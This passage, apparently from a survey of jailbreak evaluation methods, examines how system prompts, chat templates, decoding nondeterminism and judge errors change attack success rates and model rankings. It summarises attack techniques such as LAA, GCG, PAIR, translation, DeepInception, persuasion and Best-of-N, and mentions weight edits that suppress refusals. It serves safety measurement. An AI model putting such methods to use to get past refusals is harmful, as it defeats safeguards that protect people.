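| Average of all 15 roles | 52% | 25% |

The 7B model is safer than the 13B model under the default prompt, but the 13B model is safer with 13 of the 15 roles, usually by a wide margin. Testing only the default prompt would therefore rank the two models incorrectly for most of the roles the study sampled.

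### How far these results extend

The largest effect depends heavily on the choice of requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B again rose from about 2% by default to 54% with the conscientious persona. But on MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, LAA never succeeded on this model under any persona. The judge there was a keyword rule, which gave nearly the same scores as GPT-4 on the original 50 requests (2% and 56%), so the change of judge doesn't explain the difference.

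The extraverted persona affected Llama 3.1 8B more consistently, lowering its score on all three collections, from 90% to 38% on AdvBench, 97% to 69% on MaliciousInstruct and 90% to 60% on JailbreakBench. On MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, this moved it from last or joint last among the seven models to fourth.

The wording of a system prompt also affects the scores. For Llama 2 13B, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase each persona and kept ten close paraphrases of each. The five traits ranked in the same order by average score as they had with the original prompts, and the trait accounted for about 74% of the variance among the paraphrases. But all five averages were higher than the original scores, by 6 to 17 points. The original agreeable persona scored 6%, below the default of 14%, while its paraphrases averaged 18%. A team that reworded the prompt slightly could therefore conclude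 that agreeableness makes this model less safe instead of safer.

An attacker who knows the system prompt could prepare the attack with that prompt in place. With LAA, this made little difference, and the scores depended instead on the persona in place when the model answered. On six of the seven models, no score changed by more than four points, and on Llama 2 7B the largest change was 12 points. About 80% of the character strings the search produced were identical with and without the persona.

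The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict, from Llama 2 13B's internal activations just before its reply, whether an attack would succeed. Personas that moved the activations further in the "success" direction also had higher ASRs, with a correlation of 0.94. With the same classifier, the correlation for the 15 role prompts was 0.61. This suggests that a system prompt shifts something related to refusal before the model starts its reply, though the researchers don't claim that the shift causes the jailbreak.

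To summarize how much a model's score varies, they propose a sensitivity indicator,

$$1 - 2\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ASR, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the default and the five personas. It equals 1 when the score never changes. Under LAA, Llama 3 8B gets 0.88 and Llama 3.1 8B gets 0.62, although their default scores are almost the same. The indicator needs careful reading. Vicuna has the highest value in the table, 0.98, because LAA nearly always succeeds on it. Llama 3.1 has a low value because every persona made it safer than the default, which is hardly a reason to prefer Llama 3.

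All these scores come from greedy decoding. In tests on Llama 2 7B, higher temperatures brought the personas' scores closer together under LAA and spread them apart under AutoDAN. The researchers suggest that random sampling partly hides the persona's effect under LAA.

For AutoDAN, the paper suggests that the attack prompt determines the reply so strongly under greedy decoding that the persona has little influence. Greedy decoding could also be hiding differences between personas, because it will probably produce a refusal whether a request's success probability is 5% or 40%. PAIR's scores stayed between 0% and 18% with no clear trend.

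### Prompts and templates that help one model and not another

Two comparisons of Llama and Qwen models show that changing a single setting can change how the models rank on robustness. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) edited the models' weights to suppress refusals, then tested them on 159 HarmBench requests with and without each model's default system prompt. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) sent 210 plain harmful questions to unedited models with and without the chat template.

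| Setting | Llama model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 22.6% (Llama 2 7B) | 79.2% (Qwen 7B) |
| No system prompt | 79.9% (Llama 2 7B) | 74.8% (Qwen 7B) |
| Chat template | 16.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 42.4% (Qwen3 4B) |
| No chat template | 32.9% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 24.3% (Qwen3 4B) |

In both comparisons, the Llama model has the lower ASR with its normal prompt or template and the higher ASR without it. In the first comparison, the reversal is by five points on 159 requests, which could easily be chance, but the loss of a 57-point lead could not. In the second, the template roughly halved Llama's ASR and raised Qwen's by 18 points. Both models complied more often when the questions broke off in mid-sentence, and the order reversed in the same way, with wider gaps.

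The wording of the default prompts doesn't seem to fully explain the first result. Llama 2's prompt has a long list of things to avoid, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave Llama's prompt to the Qwen models, Qwen 7B's ASR barely changed, from 79.2% to 75.5%. They then tried 12 prompt conditions on both 7B models, most with some safety wording. Llama's ASR averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The same wording therefore affects the two models very differently, perhaps because training led them to give system prompts different weight.

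*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of the template's markers from that of the safety text. On Llama 2 7B, 11.75% of 400 plain harmful requests succeeded in a minimal layout without the model's instruction markers. Adding the markers, which contain no safety text, cut this to 2.75%, and adding Meta's safety prompt as well brought it below 1%.

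They also wrapped each request in the standard wording of Alpaca, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, while keeping the chat format. This raised Llama 2's ASR from 2.75% to 4.75% but cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.25% to 9.75%. Llama 2 was still safer, but its lead shrank from about 25 points to 5. With the safety prompt, both models scored below 1%.

The broadest study gives a more reassuring picture, at least for plain requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. They included safe requests as well as harmful ones, because a model can refuse more harmful requests either by recognizing them better or by refusing more of everything. To separate these, they used two measures from signal detection theory:

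$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means the model distinguishes harmful from safe requests better. A lower $c$ means it refuses both kinds more readily.

System prompts mainly changed $c$, which averaged 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering. The shift went the same way in all 13 models. At a $d'$ of 2.4, a typical value in the study, a model with the lower $c$ refuses about 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. A model can therefore rise in a jailbreak ranking because its system prompt makes it more cautious in general, so that it also refuses more safe requests.

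The differences between models were much larger than the differences between prompts, which suggests changing the prompt would rarely reorder models that are far apart. But the statistical analysis estimated only the average effect of each kind of prompt, not whether a prompt affected some models more than others, which could change their order. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each and didn't use jailbreak attacks like LAA, where the largest persona effects appeared.

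### A shared prompt or the recommended one

An evaluator who compares models has to choose between giving them all the same system prompt and giving each the one its developer recommends. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reports a test of 11 models at the same temperature, top-p and top-k. None had a system prompt, so that refusals would reflect each model's own safety training. If the test had used developers' prompts, a developer could have improved a model's rank just by adding safety instructions. Leaving out the system prompt also has a practical justification for open-weight models because, as Arditi and colleagues point out, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the prompt.

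But the same system prompt affects models differently. With no system message, Llama 3.1 8B had a far lower ASR under GCG, while the edited Llama 2 7B had a far higher ASR, so omitting the prompt favours the first model and penalizes the second. Using the same non-empty prompt for every model has the same problem. Judging by the 12 prompts that Arditi and colleagues tried, the choice of wording could largely determine Llama 2's score but would hardly affect Qwen's. Models can't sensibly share a chat template, because each needs the markers it was trained with.

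The case for recommended settings is that they test the product people use. HarmBench takes this approach and specifies each model's default system prompt. This suits commercial chatbots, whose users can't remove the prompt. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes an attacker who controls only the message. However, the score describes the model and prompt together, so it may not apply to a company that writes its own prompt for a tutoring or data analysis assistant.

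The developer's recommendation can also be unclear. Lyu and colleagues describe the long safety prompt as Meta's recommendation for Llama 2 and note that Meta used it in all the safety tests in its technical report. Beyer and colleagues ran Llama 2 without a system prompt and described that as the recommended setup. Two careful teams could each follow what they understood to be the developer's advice and get very different scores.

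Whether to test with a system prompt depends on who will use the ranking. Someone choosing a finished chatbot needs the score with its real system prompt, and a company building its own assistant should test with the one it plans to use. For deciding whether to release a model's weights, the score without a system prompt matters more, because attackers can remove the prompt. Publishing both scores, as Arditi and colleagues did, also shows which comparisons depend on the choice. Their edited Llama 2 13B had a lower ASR than Qwen 14B both with the default system prompts (6.9% against 84.3%) and without them (61.0% against 74.8%), but the order of the two 7B models changed when the prompts were removed.

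## Variation that remains at temperature zero

An evaluator can fix the system prompt, the chat template and the attack prompt, set the temperature to 0, and still get different verdicts between runs. Larsen found that verdicts changed for 5.1% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, though some of those changes came from the judge. The rest come mostly from rounding when the model's token scores are computed.

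### Why greedy answers can differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010:

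$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \to 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) \to 1010.$$

Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

A language model computes each token's score from many such sums. A graphics chip divides this work among many cores, but the software that runs language models already avoids sums whose order depends on which core finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was identical every time. Differences in core timing therefore don't explain why answers vary, although they are a common explanation.

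The order depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute one request's entire sum. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds their partial totals. In the example, one core gets 1,000, but two cores, one holding the 1,000 and the other adding the 4s, get 1,010. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the changes look random to any one user.

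These differences are usually too small to change which token the model picks. In the phishing example, "Sorry" had a score of 3 and "This" a score of 2, and no plausible rounding error would reverse their order. If the scores were 3.0001 and 3.0000, a different batch size might reverse it. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same. Then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed. The split reflects how often the server's workload led to each wording, not the model's probabilities for them. Rounding can only change the choice between tokens with almost equal scores, so sampling at temperature 1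 would have picked the two about equally often.

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With software that does this, all 1,000 answers were identical. This method is slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running open-weight models, adopted the method. Two laboratories may still get different answers if they use different types of chip or versions of the software.

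Rounding matters much less when an evaluator samples many answers than when they use greedy decoding. It changes each token's probability very slightly, so it barely changes a request's success probability. Under greedy decoding, the same slight change can lead the model to pick a different token.

### Commercial models at temperature 0

Someone using a commercial model over the internet can't control the batch size. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 prompts to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten times each at temperature 0. The prompts were harmless questions about facts, mathematics, programming, creative writing and reasoning, because the provider's terms of service ruled out jailbreaks. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku (197 of 200) and 58.5% for Sonnet (117 of 200).

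A single different comma breaks an exact match, so longer answers have more chances to differ. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of diverging, a 50-token answer stays the same 95% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. Sonnet's lower rate could partly reflect longer answers.

Verdicts on harmful requests probably change much less often than the text does. A refusal is usually clear from the first few words, which leaves few tokens where rounding could change the verdict. But the experiment included no harmful requests, so it can't confirm this.

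### How often refusals change

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, directly measured how batch size affects refusals. The first experiments used three open-weight models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with greedy decoding. Kadadekar ran the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32 and compared the labels that an automatic scorer gave the answers. Some prompts tested safety (harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about social bias), and others tested capability (questions about general knowledge and science).

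Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. Kadadekar later checked 63 of the flagged cases by hand and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. The others were scoring errors, such as different labels for two refusals with different wording. Correcting for these errors lowers the safety rate to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected capability rate, which undercuts the initial impression that refusals are more fragile than ordinary answers. Only one person did the checking, so 0.16% is a rough figure.

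A larger experiment with 15 models found that safety and capability labels changed at almost the same rate. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. The scorer again matched patterns in the text, so some of these changes may be scoring errors. The share of a model's answers whose text changed predicted how often its labels changed, with a correlation of 0.91, but the kind of safety training it had received did not. An evaluator can therefore find the models that need more careful testing by running some prompts at two batch sizes and counting the answers whose text differs, which takes little compute.

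Across the 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In another experiment, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch, and 28 of 31 changes were towards less safe answers. However, the server's records confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases, and the experiment could not have detected an overall effect smaller than 4.7 points. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that other people's requests make a model less safe.

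The clearest evidence about the cause comes from rerunning 55 of the flagged cases with and without software that fixes the order of addition. Under the standard version of vLLM, another program for running open-weight models, 22 labels changed. With the order fixed, no labels or text changed. Kadadekar had picked these cases because they had changed before, so 22 out of 55 is not a typical rate.

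### Judges at temperature 0

A language model acting as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program didn't set a temperature for its judge, so the provider used its default of 1, and verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time over 20 runs.

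Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation in judges' verdicts but didn't eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls to judges from two providers under several settings. Even with top-k set to 1, which leaves only the most likely token, one or two of seven borderline items got different verdicts on different runs. Because all seven items were borderline, this result isn't an error rate for a whole benchmark. If one in twenty responses were similarly borderline, about 0.7% to 1.4% of all responses would have unstable verdicts.

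*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges asked which of two answers was safer also changed their votes at temperature 0. Its explanation is that a judge can easily switch between answers it scores nearly the same, so a changed vote may only mean that the answers are about equally safe. That seems right for comparing two answers, but a jailbreak test has to record each response as a success or a failure, so a borderline response will raise or lower the ASR depending on how it is judged.

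Most repeated judgments at temperature 0 agree closely. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses for flattery five times each. The standard deviation of each response's scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. Monteuuis and colleagues ran two Llama Guard judges on their own hardware at temperature 0, and the ASR was the same whether they required one harmful verdict or ten in a row. This fits the batching explanation, because an evaluator who controls the machine can give the judge the same batches every time.

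### Whether this can change a ranking

If a share $F$ of verdicts changes between two runs, the ASR changes by at most $F$, and by that much only if every change goes in the same direction. If two models both had the highest rate that Kadadekar found, 2.39%, the gap between their ASRs would change by less than five points. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the usual effect is smaller. For a test with 100 requests, the earlier formula, $\sqrt{F/2n}$, gives a standard deviation of 1.1 points at the 2.39% rate and 0.3 points at the corrected rate of 0.16%.

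Rounding can therefore reorder models only when they are almost tied. Suppose one model fails on 20 of 100 requests and another on 22, and that 0.51% of each model's verdicts change at random from run to run. A rerun would produce a tie about 5% of the time and reverse the order about 1% of the time. Under greedy decoding, very safe models are the most likely to be reordered, because their scores differ by only a few requests. In the greedy test by Angell and colleagues, for example, three changed verdicts could reverse the order of Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4.

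Changing the system prompt moved some scores by more than 50 points, so batch size is a much smaller problem for evaluators. Rounding differences also do little to help an attacker who keeps repeating a request. When Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 0, the attack success rate rose very little.

The effect might be larger for attacks that build on earlier responses, such as PAIR, where one different word early in the search could lead to a different final prompt. Kadadekar used fixed prompts, so did not test this.

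### Models without a temperature setting

A growing number of commercial models no longer accept a temperature of 0. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record this change for several Claude models, and its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that the restriction on Claude Opus 5 also applies to both newer models. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is off.

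| Model | What happens to a temperature other than the default |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Possible error |
| Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Restricted |
| GPT-5.2 | Accepted with reasoning off |

Claude Opus 5.5 probably also has this restriction. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four changes since Opus 5 that can break existing code, and nothing in it suggests that the temperature setting has returned.

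OpenRouter ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error, so the evaluator may not notice that the setting didn't work.

Losing the temperature setting makes new models harder to compare with old ones. JailbreakBench requires temperature 0 for every model, which isn't possible with Claude Sonnet 5. The difference between a greedy score for Sonnet 4.6 and a sampled score for Sonnet 5 reflects both the model and the decoding method.

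The solution is to retest the old model at its default temperature while it is still available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, although researchers can apply for continued access.

Tamba points out that evaluators who use Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 as a judge also can't set the temperature to 0, which is the main way to make a judge's verdicts more consistent. They can use an older model as the judge or take several verdicts on each response.

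Without greedy decoding, a team replicating a test can aim only for a similar ASR, not the same answers. If a tenth of verdicts change from run to run, two single-sample tests of the same model on the same 100 requests will often differ by three points and sometimes by six. A difference of that size between two teams' results is no reason to think either result is wrong.

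## Whether more recorded successes mean more harmful answers

Sending a request 1,000 times gives the model 1,000 chances to produce a harmful answer and the judge as many chances to mislabel a harmless one as harmful. Because ASR@N needs only one recorded success per request, one such mistake is enough to count the request as a success. A high score after many attempts could mean that the model is unsafe, the judge is unreliable, or both.

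### How mistakes add up

Let $f$ be the judge's false-positive rate, the chance that it records a success for a harmless response. If every response to a request is harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ responses is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's errors. In an illustration by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that mislabels 1% of harmless responses as harmful records a false success for 39% of requests after 50 responses per request, 63% after 100, and practically all after 1,000. To keep false successes below 1% of requests, the judge can mislabel only about 1 harmless response in 10,000 if there are 100 responses per request, and 1 in a million if there are 10,000.

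The 63% is the worst case for an average error rate of 1%. Judges tend to fail on particular kinds of response, and some requests produce those kinds much more often than others. If the judge always records a false success for 1% of requests and never does for the rest, the share of false successes stays at 1% for any $N$.

Most responses in a long run are plain refusals, which are easy to judge. After 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues recorded at least one harmful answer for 17.9% of requests to Olmo 3. A judge that mislabelled 1 in 50,000 harmless answers as harmful, evenly across requests, would give a perfectly safe model about the same score. So the 17.9% could in principle consist entirely of errors, but evenly spread errors can't have been much more common than 1 in 50,000, or the figure would have been higher.

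### Why hard requests produce more false successes

A judge also has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful. Writing FPR for the false-positive rate and $p$ for a request's true success probability, the share of its recorded successes that are genuine is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}.$$

The table shows this share for a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

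| True success probability | Recorded successes that are genuine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

$N$ doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more responses doesn't make the recorded successes any more trustworthy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the same argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about a model that keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests let some faulty programs through, more attempts can't remove that risk, and it limits the accuracy that can be reached however much computing is used.

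For jailbreaks, false positives are most common on the requests that take the most attempts to succeed, and these requests account for most of the growth in ASR at large $N$. ASR at large $N$ may therefore reflect the judge's errors more than the model's behavior. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where false positives were more common on harder problems and the gap between automatic and manual scores persisted as $N$ grew.

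Missed successes matter less in a run with many samples. If the judge overlooks one harmful answer, the model may well give another, but later samples don't remove a false success from the score.

### Two equally safe models with different scores

Judge errors also distort single-response scores. Suppose a share $a$ of a model's responses is truly harmful. The judge flags a share TPR of these, and a share FPR of the remaining $1-a$, so the expected score is

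$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot a+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models look different. In their example, both models give harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet one model scores 46% and the other 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. Equal accuracy on both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

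They also cite real cases. Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook for compliance, which rarely happened with other models. Attacks can cause the same problem when a string of random-looking characters confuses the model into writing nonsense, which some judges count as a success.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for $a$ gives a corrected score:

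$$a=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Applying this correction to the two models above gives 50% for both. Epidemiologists have long used it, under the name Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to language models used as judges.

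The correction works poorly with a weak judge, because dividing by a small TPR − FPR magnifies any error in the measured score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes between measuring the judge's error rates once and measuring them separately for each model. Applying the same correction to every model can't change their order, because a higher score before the correction is still higher after it. Separate error rates are therefore needed to detect that a judge has put two models in the wrong order.

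The judge's error rates also have to be measured on the same kind of responses as the score. Maple and colleagues tested their automatic judge on 859 responses with human labels. It flagged 37.9% of the harmless responses and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. At those rates, a model that never gave a harmful response would score 37.9%, but the average score under attack in their benchmark was only 18.65%. Correcting that score would give a true rate of −42%, which is impossible. The labelled set probably contained more hard cases than the benchmark run, so its error rates don't apply there.

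### How accurate judges are

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. Five of the judges ran on the same underlying model so that the test would compare their methods, while the sixth, HarmBench's classifier, is its own model. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, performed best. It judged 92.3% of responses correctly in one set and 95.2% in the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. JailbreakBench's judge did much worse, and more than a third of the successes it recorded on the second set were wrong.

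If a judge wrongly marks 3.9% of harmless responses as successes, it would record at least one false success in fifty harmless responses 86% of the time. But the 3.9% rate comes from a set with no refusals, so this estimate applies only to a model that always writes something a judge could mistake for compliance.

A much bleaker result comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, either as plain requests or with one of four attacks: GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. A StrongREJECT judge selected the responses it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 were actually harmful, or 22%. (The percentages printed beside the counts are the wrong way round.)

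The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset in which half the responses were harmful. Their accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and up to 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't solve the problem. On Llama's responses, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

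This doesn't mean that judges guess at random in ordinary use, because the test left out every response that StrongREJECT had rated safe, including the plain refusals that are easy to judge, and kept those that one judge had already misjudged. Mu's judges did far better even on a set without refusals, so the selection of misleading responses probably explains much of the difference. But the flagged responses are the ones that matter for ASR@N, because any one of them is enough to count a request as a success.

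Schwinn and colleagues corrected the scores by multiplying each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. In the comparison the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction suits an attack that stops at its first recorded success, but it is too harsh when a request has several flagged responses, because only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. Nobody labelled the unflagged responses, so the corrected scores leave out any harmful answers that the judge missed.

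The reversal doesn't undermine the original Best-of-N results, since Hughes and colleagues reviewed flagged responses by hand. It is more of a problem for the GCG experiment in which Gemma 3 1B's score overtook Llama 3.1 8B's when the number of answers rose from one to fifty. That experiment relied on StrongREJECT scores with the same 0.5 threshold. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied with the model being judged and was slightly lower for smaller models. Some of Gemma's larger rise could therefore come from judging errors.

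They advise collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are genuine, five responses have a 71% chance of including at least one genuine one, assuming independence. But if the model never truly answers a request, all five flags are wrong. Extra flagged responses are therefore most useful if a person reads them.

### One set of attacks under three judges

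Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change a ranking. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. They judged the results separately with a keyword rule, the classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained for their experiments with decoding settings, and a larger Qwen3 model given StrongREJECT's written instructions.

Four of the attacks are new here. One translates the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the response back into English. DeepInception hides the request in layers of fiction, the persuasion attack adds arguments for answering it, and the in-context attack puts examples of compliance before it. The table gives each attack's average ASR over the three models.

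| Attack | Responses per request | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
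| In-context | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| None | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first under the keyword rule and the classifier but last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring program had selected for this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal, so the keyword rule counts them as successes, although they give the attacker nothing new.

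The three highest scores under the keyword rule all come from attacks that collect several responses per request. False positives would produce this pattern, but the attacks differ in too many other ways to prove that false positives caused it.

No judge is the strictest for every attack. The classifier recorded no successes for DeepInception, while the Qwen3 judge recorded 37.3%. Without human labels for these responses, we can't tell which is closer to the truth. The model behind the Qwen3 judge also wrote the persuasion attack's prompts and guided PAIR's search, so the judge isn't independent of those attacks. An attack that uses the same model as the final judge may find prompts that suit that judge.

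The ranking of the models changed much less. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna had the highest attack success rate and Llama 2 the lowest under all three judges.

| Model | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

Three models are too few to establish a general rule, and the gap between Qwen3 and Llama 2 under the classifier is only three points.

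### Changing the number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two of the attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts each could make, using the Qwen3 judge throughout. In the original test, DeepInception had one response per request and scored 32%, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. In the new test, DeepInception had five responses per request and scored 66%, while rewriting ran a single search of up to five rounds and scored 16%.

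For rewriting, the change reduced both the number of responses and the number of starting points, so the experiment can't show which lowered its score. DeepInception's rise is easier to interpret because only the number of responses changed. If all requests had been equally easy, its score should have risen from 32% to about 85%. It rose to 66%, as expected if some requests are harder than others. Part of the rise could still be false positives, since the judge had five chances to make a mistake.

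### One hundred answers to unaltered requests

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. The keyword rule gave an ASR of 100%, the trained classifier 80%, and the Qwen3 judge 50%. With one response per request, all three judges had given this model 0%.

Some of the responses that passed the keyword rule were incoherent text containing words from the request. One researcher reviewed the results by hand and estimated that about 42% of the requests had truly succeeded. This check was informal and had no written criteria, but it largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the cases that judge had counted as successes.

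If the manual figure is roughly right, more than half of the keyword rule's successes were false. But repeated sampling raised the true rate from about 0% to about 42% without any attack. This experiment therefore supports the objection that large-$N$ scores are inflated, but false successes don't account for all of the increase.

### Asking the judge again

A judge that samples its verdicts makes random errors as well as systematic ones. To measure the random errors, Monteuuis and colleagues had the judge label the same responses repeatedly and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". They compared using one, five and ten verdicts per response, at judge temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

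In the paper's standard setup, with the judge at 0.5, requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. PAIR still ranked above TAP, and TAP above Best-of-N.

Raising the judge's temperature had a larger effect. With ten required verdicts, the ASR of Crescendo fell from 86% at a judge temperature of 0 to 32% at 1. Over the eleven combinations tested, the drop ranged from 15 to 54 points. (The paper's introduction describes this effect as inflation, but its results show a fall.) Because the drop was much larger for some attacks than for others, a high judge temperature could change their ranking.

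The fall measures how inconsistent the judge is, and doesn't mean that most of Crescendo's successes were false. Even if every one of those responses were harmful, a judge that recognized this 90% of the time would call a response harmful ten times in a row only 35% of the time, which would produce roughly the same drop. The result is also imprecise, because the paper mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts. With five seeds each, a drop of 54 points means that 27 of 50 results changed.

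Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the stricter rule during the attack's search, accepting a prompt only if ten new responses in a row were judged harmful. Compared with accepting a prompt after one success, this raised the final score under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 points. Many prompts with one success had worked only by chance, so requiring repeated successes selected prompts that kept working later.

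The judge's temperature during the search made little difference to most attacks, but it changed Best-of-N's score by up to 30 points when the larger of the two judges guided the search. Best-of-N stops as soon as the judge records a success, so a noisy judge can end the search on a harmless response. This is direct evidence of the problem with large $N$, although the effect didn't appear with the smaller judge.

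### Choosing between the two success rules

Requiring every attempt to succeed removes most chance verdicts, but as the example of model B showed, it also hides requests that succeed only occasionally. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) therefore counts any single success, and argues that a safety test should show what a model can produce. In its data, much of the increase in recorded successes came from going from a small to a moderate number of samples. Larger numbers mainly added cost and variability.

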